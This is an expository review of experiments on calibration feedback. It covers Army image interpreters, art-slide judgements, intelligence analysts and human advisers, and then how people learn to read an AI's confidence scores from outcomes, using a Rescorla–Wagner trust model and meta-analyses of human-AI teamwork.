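The US Army study *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters* (Thomas and Sadacca, 1967) tested what happens when people get both kinds of feedback. On three successive days, 60 trainee image interpreters about to graduate searched aerial photographs for vehicles, artillery and fortifications, and gave each identification a confidence from 0% to 100%. They were generally overconfident, and only about four in ten identifications were correct on the first day. On the second and third mornings, three groups of 15 got feedback on the previous day's work and a fourth group got none. Thomas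 and Sadacca scored how inaccurate the confidence ratings were by comparing stated confidence with the share correct at each level, so lower scores are better.

| Feedback each morning | Average inaccuracy score, days two and three |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Summary sheet, plus marked answer sheets and photographs | 41.8 |
| Summary sheet | 35.5 |
| Summary sheet, plus results said to come from earlier classes | 32.5 |

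The summary sheet showed how often the trainee had been right at each confidence level and whether the ratings were too high or too low. Some trainees also got their own marked answers, which showed the objects they had misidentified, but their confidence ratings were less accurate than those of trainees with the summary sheet alone. Thomas and Sadacca suggest that the trainees with both paid less attention to the summary. With 15 people per group, this is suggestive at best. The size of the summary sheet's benefit is also uncertain. All the groups scored about 39 (lower is better) on the first day. The group with the summary sheet improved to 32.0 on the second day and went back to 38.9 on the third, when the photographs were harder, while the group without feedback got worse on both days. None of the feedback affected how many objects the trainees identified correctly.

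### Better judgement or just lower confidence?

Stone and Opel looked more closely at what people learn from a calibration summary. Their 84 students saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them easy and half hard, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, which consisted of a calibration graph of their 100 answers and a few minutes of individual advice, mostly to be careful with extreme probabilities. A second group received environmental feedback, which consisted of a half-hour art history lecture and a practice quiz. A third group got no feedback. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

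| Before → after | Calibration graph | Art history lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
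| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The graph reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, but it made students considerably more overconfident on the easy slides because their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since students without feedback also became less overconfident on the easy slides, and the drop with the graph was not reliably larger.

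The Brier scores show how little calibration feedback can help someone who doesn't know the subject. Anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. On the hard slides, students with the graph improved from 0.293 to 0.259, which is still slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Only the lecture brought students' scores below 0.25.

Students who saw the graph rarely used 0% or 100% afterwards, and most of their answers fell between 30% and 70%. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answers. Calibration at each level changed much less, so the students who saw the graph became less overconfident mostly by avoiding the levels where they had done worst.

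A study of intelligence analysts suggests that such training can simply make people less confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course gave them the correct answers to practice questions and reports on their calibration, and taught techniques such as imagining that an estimate had turned out wrong and explaining why. The test asked about city populations. For some questions, analysts judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and gave their confidence. For others, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

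Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true-or-false answers. The course lowered their confidence on both. Their calibration on the ranges improved greatly, but their underconfidence on the true-or-false answers got worse. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, which suggests the course didn't teach a general skill. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false questions. The study had no untrained comparison group. The course material also covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better.

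There is some evidence that practice on general questions can help with real forecasts. In the forecasting tournament reported in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this only a proof of concept, because the effect was small and they don't know which part of the app produced it.

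### The case for outcome feedback

Some people seem to become well calibrated mainly through experience. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and expert bridge players are the standard examples, and Kelly and Mandel note that all three get timely feedback on their judgements. A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain tomorrow learns within a day or so whether it rained.

But this comparison doesn't isolate outcome feedback. A forecaster who makes one rain forecast a day sees more than 1,800 outcomes in five years, over ten times as many as participants saw in Benson and Önkal's experiment. Those outcomes also all concern the same kind of event. Meteorologists have had calibration tables at least since Brier's 1950 paper, and Stone and Opel credit meteorologists' good calibration to explicit training. Bridge players and bettors are better evidence for outcome feedback, since they presumably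 get most of their feedback from results. But bad bettors lose money and may quit, so experienced bettors aren't a random sample.

Laboratory results on outcome feedback are also less uniform than Benson and Önkal's experiment suggests. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who found out how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In a 1997 vocabulary test by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback instead increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback helps if it gives people an accurate idea of their overall performance. On this account, seeing the results of the five practice questions worked much like getting a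 summary of overall accuracy. Kelly and Mandel also cite a 2012 study by Du and colleagues in which outcome and performance feedback together improved calibration no more than outcome feedback alone.

There is also a theoretical argument for outcome feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them correctly, should expect to be calibrated. Assessors who know the outcomes of all earlier events before each judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without outcomes, assessors facing a set of events they can't tell apart should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

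Suppose someone is about to take a long test. They think it is equally likely to be easy, in which case they would get 90% of the questions right, or hard, in which case they would get 50% right. Their probability of answering the first question correctly is 70%. Without feedback, they have no reason to change this number, so they say 70% for every question. Each of these statements is reasonable, but they know in advance that "70%" will be badly calibrated, because either about 90% or about 50% of their answers will be right. With feedback, a correct first answer raises their probability for the next question to 76%, and a wrong one lowers it to 57%. After a few dozen questions, their probability is close to 90% or 50%, depending on the test.

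For each answer, let *p* be the probability that the assessor states after taking all earlier outcomes into account, and let *d* be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Whatever the earlier outcomes were, the assessor must expect the surprise, *d* − *p*, to average zero, because otherwise they would have stated a different *p*. The surprises therefore tend to cancel out over many answers. Over *n* answers given at 70%, the average surprise has a standard error of √(0.21/*n*), which is under 5 percentage points for 100 answers and keeps shrinking as *n* grows. The argument fails without feedback, because a single unknown fact, such as the test being hard, can shift all the surprises in the same direction.

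Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Their argument does show that poor calibration on a quiz needn't be irrational when people aren't told the answers. But dependence between questions should make people underconfident about as often as overconfident, and most studies have found overconfidence. Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves think those findings are probably sound.

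The theorem also shows only that assessors should expect to be calibrated, which doesn't guarantee that they will be. Someone who starts out certain that the test is easy will keep saying 90% however many answers turn out wrong, and will still expect to be calibrated from the next question on. People may also forget outcomes, or remember them without sorting them by the confidence they had stated. Benson and Önkal's results suggest that at least one of these problems is serious, at least over the first couple of hundred cases. The theorem supports outcome feedback more strongly when a computer does the updating than when a person does.

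### Correcting someone else's confidence

Forecasters in these experiments were correcting their own numbers, while an AI user has to correct the AI's. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) suggests that people can correct a weather forecaster's numbers in the same way. Someone who hears "30%" might do best to assume 20%, if it has rained after 20% of such forecasts.

Adjusting for an AI's miscalibration is in one respect easier than correcting one's own. A forecaster who acts on a calibration graph starts using the numbers differently, so the graph goes out of date. Reading a table about an AI's scores doesn't change them, so a user can keep looking up each score in the table as long as the AI and the mix of cases stay the same. But a forecaster's next graph shows whether the correction was about right, while the next summary of the AI's record doesn't show how the user has been reading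 its scores.

A user also can't avoid the extreme numbers, as Stone and Opel's students did. The closest equivalent is to discount all of the AI's high scores, which could go wrong in the same way as the analysts' training. If an AI is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones, a user who has learned that it is "overconfident" will trust it too little on the easy ones.

Experiments with human advisers test the analogy more directly, because participants have to interpret another person's confidence. These experiments suggest that people can learn whether an adviser's confidence carries any information. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Participants gave a first answer, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers and then gave a final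 answer, meeting each adviser about 100 times. Every adviser sounded sure half of the time and unsure otherwise. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each accuracy, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure, while the other was equally accurate whether she sounded sure or not. Pescetelli and Yeung call this difference calibration, but in the terms used here it is discrimination.

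Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Participants in both gr​oups combined placed more trust in advisers who were more accurate and in those whose confidence was informative. The group with the tone gave extra weight to confident advice when the adviser's confidence was informative. In the group without the tone, this difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the experiment found no reliable difference between the two groups.

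Participants without the tone could still learn, because they could compare the advice with their own answers. If a participant is right with probability *a* and an adviser independently with probability *b*, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser in 62% of cases and with the 60% adviser in 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Participants can learn which adviser is more accurate faster if they give more weight to disagreements about answers they felt sure of. Judging advisers by agreement fails when the participant and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because agreement then makes a bad adviser look good. Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions in further experiments. Their first experiment had only 23 people in each group, so it can't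 rule out a modest benefit from the tone.

The participants' preference for accurate advisers wasn't always wise. The adviser with 60% accuracy and informative confidence was right only 20% of the time when she sounded unsure. A listener who followed her when she sounded sure and did the opposite when she sounded unsure would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a listener who followed the best of the other three advisers.

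People did worse when the adviser's confidence was informative but consistently too high or too low. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 people watch two fictitious players guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Participants saw each player's answer and confidence, and then the correct answer. Every 30 trials they also saw how often each player had been right so far and how confident each had been on average. Participants then placed their own bets in cases where the two players disagreed, without seeing the pictures.

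A player who was usually 15 percentage points too confident was too confident by about that much every time, so the correction was simply to subtract 15 from any confidence the player stated. Stanciu and Fiser measured how many points less confident one player could be than the other before participants stopped preferring that player's answer.

| Players | Head start the record justified | Head start participants gave |
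|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, one more accurate | 15 points to the more accurate | 13 points to the more accurate |
| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one underconfident | 15 points to the underconfident | 4 points to the calibrated |
| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one overconfident | 15 points to the calibrated | None |

Participants noticed a difference in accuracy and gave it nearly the right weight. When the players were equally accurate but differed in how confident they usually sounded, participants didn't correct for it, and with the underconfident player they adjusted slightly in the wrong direction. All three results fit a simple rule in which participants added something for a player's accuracy but never subtracted the player's usual confidence. When Stanciu and Fiser asked participants whom they would rather work with in future, 77% chose the calibrated player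 over the equally accurate underconfident one.

These participants had both outcome feedback and regular summaries, and the two together weren't enough. But the summaries were weaker than a calibration table. They showed average confidence and overall accuracy as positions on scales with verbal labels, and participants had to work out the difference for two players at once. A calibration table makes that difference plain, for example by showing that answers given at 90% confidence were right 75% of the time. Participants also varied widely in how they treated the overconfident player, so some may have corrected for the overconfidence while others did the opposite. Li and Steyvers' participants, who had only one AI to track and much larger differences to notice, did learn to reinterpret its confidence from outcomes alone.

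## How do people update their reading of AI confidence after each outcome?

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which 200 people learned about an AI from outcomes alone. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, rounded to the nearest ten. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for a correct judgement.

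The dots were a cover story, with equal numbers of each colour, so watching them closely didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so always giving the same judgement would score about 50%. Participants could do better only by learning how the confidence scores related to right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was. They randomly assigned participants to four groups whose AIs attached different scores to right and wrong answers.

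| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved, and the first three ended about ten percentage points below the 97% that an ideal observer would score. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, while still accepting 92% of its right ones. Unlike some trained forecasters, they had not simply become more sceptical.

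The reversed group's average of 69% combines learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted participants as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The cutoff is rough, since someone guessing at random has a 13% chance of passing it and someone who is right 70% of the time has a 23% chance of failing. Even so, if the non-learners were right about half the time, the learners would have averaged about 84%, nearly as good as the other groups. Most people who worked out that high confidence was a bad sign could apparently use that knowledge well.

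### A curve with two adjustable parts

To explain how participants learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each person reads the AI's scores through a curve. It has the same form as the one Guthrie and Franck use to recalibrate forecasts. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's perceived chance that the AI is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

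The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and it alone determines how the person reads a score of 50%, because the log-odds of 50% is zero. The slope *w* is sensitivity to confidence, or how much the reading changes when the score changes. Someone who takes every score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone who ignores the scores has *w* = 0, and someone who trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher has a negative *w*.

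Li and Steyvers estimated that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. With these values, a person reads "10%" as 29%, "50%" as 65% and "90%" as 89%. So the average participant initially trusted low and middling scores too much and took high ones almost at face value. The starting slope, *w*, varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

After each trial, both parts of the curve change according to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe Pavlovian conditioning. The learner compares the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the perceived chance *v*. The difference, δ = *g* − *v*, is the prediction error. Then

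$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where the learning rates α_b and α_w control the size of each step. Suppose a learner pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they had given to what happened. Raising *b* slightly changes the penalty by *v* − *g* per unit, and raising *w* changes it by the same amount multiplied by the log-odds of the score. The rule moves each part in the direction that reduces the penalty.

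The log-odds factor is zero at 50% confidence, so an outcome there can't change the slope. An error at 90% lowers the slope, since it suggests that high scores mean less than the person thought. An error at 10% raises it, because the low score correctly indicated that an error was likely.

Le Denmat, Desender and Verguts (2026), in *Learning to be confident*, apply the same idea to how people learn to judge their own confidence. In their account, each outcome corrects the previous estimate in proportion to the error. The rule uses only the current *b* and *w*, with no memory of past cases, so it plausibly explains how people learn from more outcomes than they could tally in their heads.

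### One update, step by step

Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees the AI give a wrong answer at 90% confidence. The overconfidence group's learning rates for wrong answers were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. This example combines group averages to illustrate the rule, so it doesn't describe any actual participant.

1. The log-odds of 90% is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The curve gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 89%.
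2. The AI was wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
5. The next time the AI gives a score of 90%, the curve gives 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, or a perceived accuracy of 82%.

One error therefore lowers the reading of "90%" by about eight percentage points. It also changes the reading of every other score, as the next table shows. The last two columns show other single outcomes, each starting from the same values. The right answer uses the same group's rates for such answers, 0.29 for baseline trust and 0.55 for sensitivity.

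| Stated confidence | Reading at the start | After an error at 90% | After an error at 50% | After a right answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 58% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% | 67% | 71% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 86% | 92% |

This spillover speeds up learning, but an error at one confidence score also lowers people's trust at other scores where the AI may be reliable.

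After one error, the model's learner drops to 82%, about the same as an ideal statistician who trusted "90%" as if they had already seen nine right answers in ten. After three errors in a row, the statistician would be at 69% and the learner at 60%, because the statistician gives each new case less weight as the record grows. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) makes the same contrast for a simpler task, in which a Rescorla–Wagner learner's rate stays constant while the equivalent Bayesian learner's rate on trial *t* is 1/(*t* + 1). A constant rate gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones, which helps if the AI may have changed but wastes evidence if the AI is stable.

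People may not update at a constant rate either. In the three experiments in *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning*, people revised their beliefs less after feedback as they became surer of what they knew. Li and Steyvers correctly predicted 75% of participants' judgements with their model, but they don't report whether a version with shrinking rates would have done better.

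### Which outcomes teach most?

Under this rule, people learn most from surprises. If a participant takes "90%" to mean an 89% chance that the AI is right, a wrong answer produces a prediction error about eight times as large as a right answer does. The learning rates can increase or reduce this difference. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for right and wrong answers and found them very unequal in two of the groups.

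| Group | Baseline trust: AI right | Baseline trust: AI wrong | Sensitivity: AI right | Sensitivity: AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In the overconfidence group, errors mainly lowered baseline trust, and correct answers mainly raised sensitivity. The pattern was reversed in the underconfidence group. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give the most weight to the outcomes that best reveal how an AI is miscalibrated, such as confident mistakes by an overconfident AI.

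This isn't a general preference for good or bad news. *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* found in two experiments that about nine in ten participants had a higher learning rate for outcomes that were better than expected. If Li and Steyvers' participants had already had this kind of bias before the task, both groups should have shown the same asymmetry.

But the overconfident AI rarely made the confident mistakes that Li and Steyvers describe. Its wrong answers typically came with 50% confidence, and only about one in 70 of them had a score of 80% or more. The next table compares its actual accuracy, which follows from the experiment's design, with participants' readings. The readings come from the average starting values and the group's averages on the last trial, when *b* was −1.9 and *w* was about 2.8.

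| Stated confidence | AI actually right | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 70% | 26% | 77% | 62% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | over 99% | 89% | 99% |

The AI was overconfident overall, with an average confidence score of about 69% and an accuracy of 50%, but it was underconfident when it gave a score of 80% or 90%. Participants correctly learned to trust "90%" more than they had at the start. Errors at 90% were so rare that probably nobody in the group saw one, so the worked update shows how the rule would handle such an error, not what usually happened. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can learn to read "90%" as "about 75%", the correction needed for the AI in the running example.

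The design may also explain the unequal learning rates. The overconfident AI's wrong answers had scores spread evenly around 50%, so their effects on the slope were small and tended to cancel out. Its right answers came mostly at 80% and 90%, where each one raised the slope. For the underconfident AI, the wrong answers had the extreme scores and the right ones clustered around 50%. In both groups, sensitivity had a higher learning rate for outcomes at extreme scores, while baseline trust had a higher rate for outcomes near 50%. Participants may have sought out the most informative outcomes, as Li and Steyvers suggest, or the pattern may have come from where the outcomes fell on the scale. Comparing their model with one that used equal rates would help to distinguish these explanations, but Li and Steyvers don't report that comparison.

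Learning rates are hard to interpret. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* tests whether apparent asymmetry in learning rates could instead reflect a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Li and Steyvers' model doesn't account for this tendency. It also estimates six quantities for each person from 50 right-or-wrong judgements, though pooling information across participants makes those estimates steadier.

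It would be a mistake to treat the rates as fixed traits that users would bring to another AI. Suppose an AI gives every answer at 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time. For each unit of prediction error, a right answer moves the log-odds of the user's reading by α_b + α_w × 2.20². With the overconfidence group's rates, that is about 2.94 for right answers and 0.70 for wrong ones. If *v* is the user's average reading in the long run, upward and downward movements balance when

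$$0.75 \times 2.94 \times (1-v) = 0.25 \times 0.70 \times v$$

This gives an average reading of about 93%, although the AI is right only 75% of the time. With equal learning rates for right and wrong answers, the average would be 75%. Asymmetric learning that suited one AI could therefore make a user permanently misjudge another.

Learning rates also separate learners from non-learners in the reversed group. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their sensitivity at a rate of 0.50 and non-learners at 0.015. Both began with positive slopes, but by the end the average slope was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners. Li and Steyvers attribute the non-learners' failure to their low rates, but they estimated those rates from the same judgements they used to identify the non-learners, so a low rate may just be another way of describing someone who didn't improve. The slope near zero also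 suggests that non-learners had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but hadn't discovered that it was a bad one.

### Do people update this way in other experiments?

An earlier experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), did include errors at high confidence. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, used its confidence to judge whether each was right, and bet up to ten cents on that judgement. They learned the outcome immediately. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers. One group saw only answers whose confidence was a fair guide to their correctness. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given at 70–100% confidence, and then 45 more like the first ten.

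The five errors had a lasting effect. The group that saw them bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that did not. A third group, which saw five right answers given at only 10–40% confidence, lost less trust. This fits the idea that people learn more from confident errors than from unconfident successes. However, the AI was normally right 70% of the time, which also made the errors more surprising than the right answers.

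The slow recovery fits the learning rule less well. With constant learning rates as high as those in Li and Steyvers' experiment, normal answers should soon outweigh five old errors. In a follow-up that varied the number of errors, participants who saw five correctly judged whether the AI was right 86% of the time up to the 40th question and 90% afterwards, so their judgement recovered. But their bets stayed at about 5.4 cents, compared with 6.6 to 6.8 cents for people who saw no such errors. They seem to have learned again when the AI was right but remained reluctant to bet on it, which a model of perceived accuracy alone would not capture.

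People may also update in occasional jumps instead of after every outcome. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, ten trials each. They saw no confidence scores, but after each outcome they estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. Before each task, they also stated how far one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, which showed how firmly they held their initial belief. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied for beliefs held that firmly.

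*The Belief Update Gate*, the reanalysis of this experiment, found that 67% of the estimates didn't change after an outcome. Large surprises were more likely to change them. When estimates did change, they moved by close to the Bayesian amount on average, so "half the right step" is partly the result of averaging many unchanged estimates with fewer full steps. Participants may have revised their beliefs slightly without moving the slider, so the unchanged estimates don't prove that they learned nothing. Li and Steyvers' participants only judged each answer right or wrong, so it's hard to tell whether their beliefs changed smoothly or in a few sudden steps.

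The reanalysis also compared models of each person's estimates on each task. A model with no updating fitted best in 36% of cases. Among the models with updating, a prediction-error rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best most often, in 26% of cases. This gives the asymmetric rule limited independent support. When the researchers simulated people who followed that rule for ten trials, their method identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

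*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests several simple ways to estimate a user's trust. One raises trust after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one, in proportion to the AI's confidence, so a right answer at 90% raises trust more than one at 60%. Pescetelli and Yeung similarly weighted human advisers' successes and failures by how sure the advisers had sounded. Under a prediction-error rule, the right answer at 90% instead has less effect on baseline trust, because the user already expected it to be right. Both rules lower trust sharply after confident errors, so experiments would have to compare how right answers at different confidence levels affect trust to tell the rules apart.

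### How far does the result reach?

Li and Steyvers made the pattern easy to find so that people could learn it in about nine minutes. With the running example's AI, even a user who knew the whole table could judge only 62 of 100 answers correctly, not 97. They would do this by saying "wrong" at 50% confidence and "right" at every other level. Always saying "right" would get 60 correct, so feedback on each judgement would give them very little sign that they were reading the scores better.

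Participants could also succeed without learning any probabilities. With the overconfident AI, they could judge answers almost perfectly by calling them right when the AI's confidence was 80% or higher and wrong otherwise. Li and Steyvers inferred perceived accuracy from how often participants judged answers right at each confidence score, and never asked for a percentage. A cutoff was enough for this task, but a user who is right 80% of the time without the AI needs to know whether "90%" means 75% or 85% accuracy to decide whether to rely on it.

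The AI's miscalibration was also the same on every trial. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current language models are most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A single curve learned from mixed questions would fit neither kind, so the user would have to recognise which questions were hard and learn a separate curve for them.

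Li and Steyvers designed their task so that the dots gave participants no basis for a judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their estimates moved most when the recommendation contradicted a strong belief, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with a strong belief. The AI gave no confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show how people would combine a score with their own view, but it does suggest that the effect of an AI's answer depends heavily on what the user already thinks.

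Immediate feedback also made learning easier, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes arrive late or never. No group in their experiment received a calibration summary, so it didn't test whether people learn better from outcomes than from summaries. People might well have learned faster from a summary, because a table of 50 answers from the overconfident AI would show almost all errors at 60% confidence and below, and almost all correct answers at 80% and above. A July 2026 conference talk, listed in MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), covered the same 200 participants and four conditions, with no group that saw such a table.

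## Does learning the outcome of each case improve decisions made with AI?

Li and Steyvers' participants learned from outcomes to read an AI's confidence scores, but no group went without feedback, and the only task was to judge whether the AI was right. Users normally also have their own answer and must choose between it and the AI's. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues to see whether outcome feedback helps with that choice.

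### A comparison across 74 studies

Each study measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. The review's measure of synergy, Hedges' *g*, is the team's performance minus that of its better member working alone, divided by the standard deviation. If *g* is zero, the team did as well as its better member. If *g* is negative, the team would have done better to let that member decide. Hedges' *g* doesn't show whether anyone learned how far to trust the AI's confidence.

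Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none of them compared people who got it with people who didn't. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session with no practice. Only three of the ten studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues point out that another review found feedback in an even smaller share of studies, 6 of 124.

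The table shows their estimates of synergy, with 95% ranges. The last column gives the probability that feedback is associated with any difference in synergy, starting from even odds.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference | Probability of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) | 70% |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) | 95% |
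| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | Not reported | 37% |

(The differences don't match a simple subtraction because each figure is the median of its own distribution.)

The evidence for feedback is weak overall. It is much stronger for AIs that explained their answers, and Berger and colleagues suggest that people can only learn which explanations to believe if they find out which answers were right. But only one estimate in the table is clearly different from zero, the −0.31 for explanations without feedback. The data therefore better support the claim that explanations without feedback are associated with poor teamwork than the claim that feedback produces good teamwork. The 0.30 estimate also comes from only five papers, one of which supplied 36 of the 65 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues list for them.

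Even a precise difference between the two sets of studies wouldn't show that feedback caused it, because researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, AIs and participants. The 2024 review found that synergy was positive when people were better than the AI at the task and negative when the AI was better. Suppose that *g* is always 0.2 when people are better and −0.3 when the AI is better, and that feedback has no effect. If people were better in 80% of the studies with feedback but only 25% of those without, the average *g* would be 0.10 with feedback and about −0.18 without. These averages are close to Berger and colleagues' estimates for all studies.

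Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, give the same warning about their much larger new review of 420 papers on generative AI. Task and study features overlap, so the review can't isolate the effect of each. With this newer AI, teams still did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% range 0.18 to 0.52) in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone.

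Averages over a whole session can also hide learning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They recommend separating the effect of first-time assistance from the "habituation effect", which is the difference, at the same point in the trial, between people who have had assistance on every case so far and people who are just starting to get it. Measuring this requires some participants to start getting assistance late. If outcome feedback works by teaching people about the AI, its benefit should appear mainly in the habituation effect, and an average over 30 cases would dilute it.

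### Feedback and explanations in the same experiment

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. An earlier version, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), contains the detailed figures. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating, including their ages and their ratings of each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples on their own, the first two for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw the AI's prediction for each one and could revise their estimates.

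Half the groups learned after each revision whether the couple had wanted a second date. Some groups saw a bar chart explaining the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Every combination of feedback and explanation had its own group, so the experiments directly tested whether the two work better together.

The measure of trust was the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved towards the AI's prediction as a share of the distance between the two:

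$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{initial prediction} - \text{final prediction}}{\text{initial prediction} - \text{AI's prediction}}$$

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller and less reliable effects.

Predictions improved less than trust did. Feedback reduced the average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, where the difference could easily be chance. The combined results for participants who saw no explanations suggest why. (Error here is the distance between the final prediction and the outcome, counted as 100% or 0%.)

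| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that improved after seeing the AI's | 57% | 57% |
| Average change in error when they improved | −30.7% | −43.3% |
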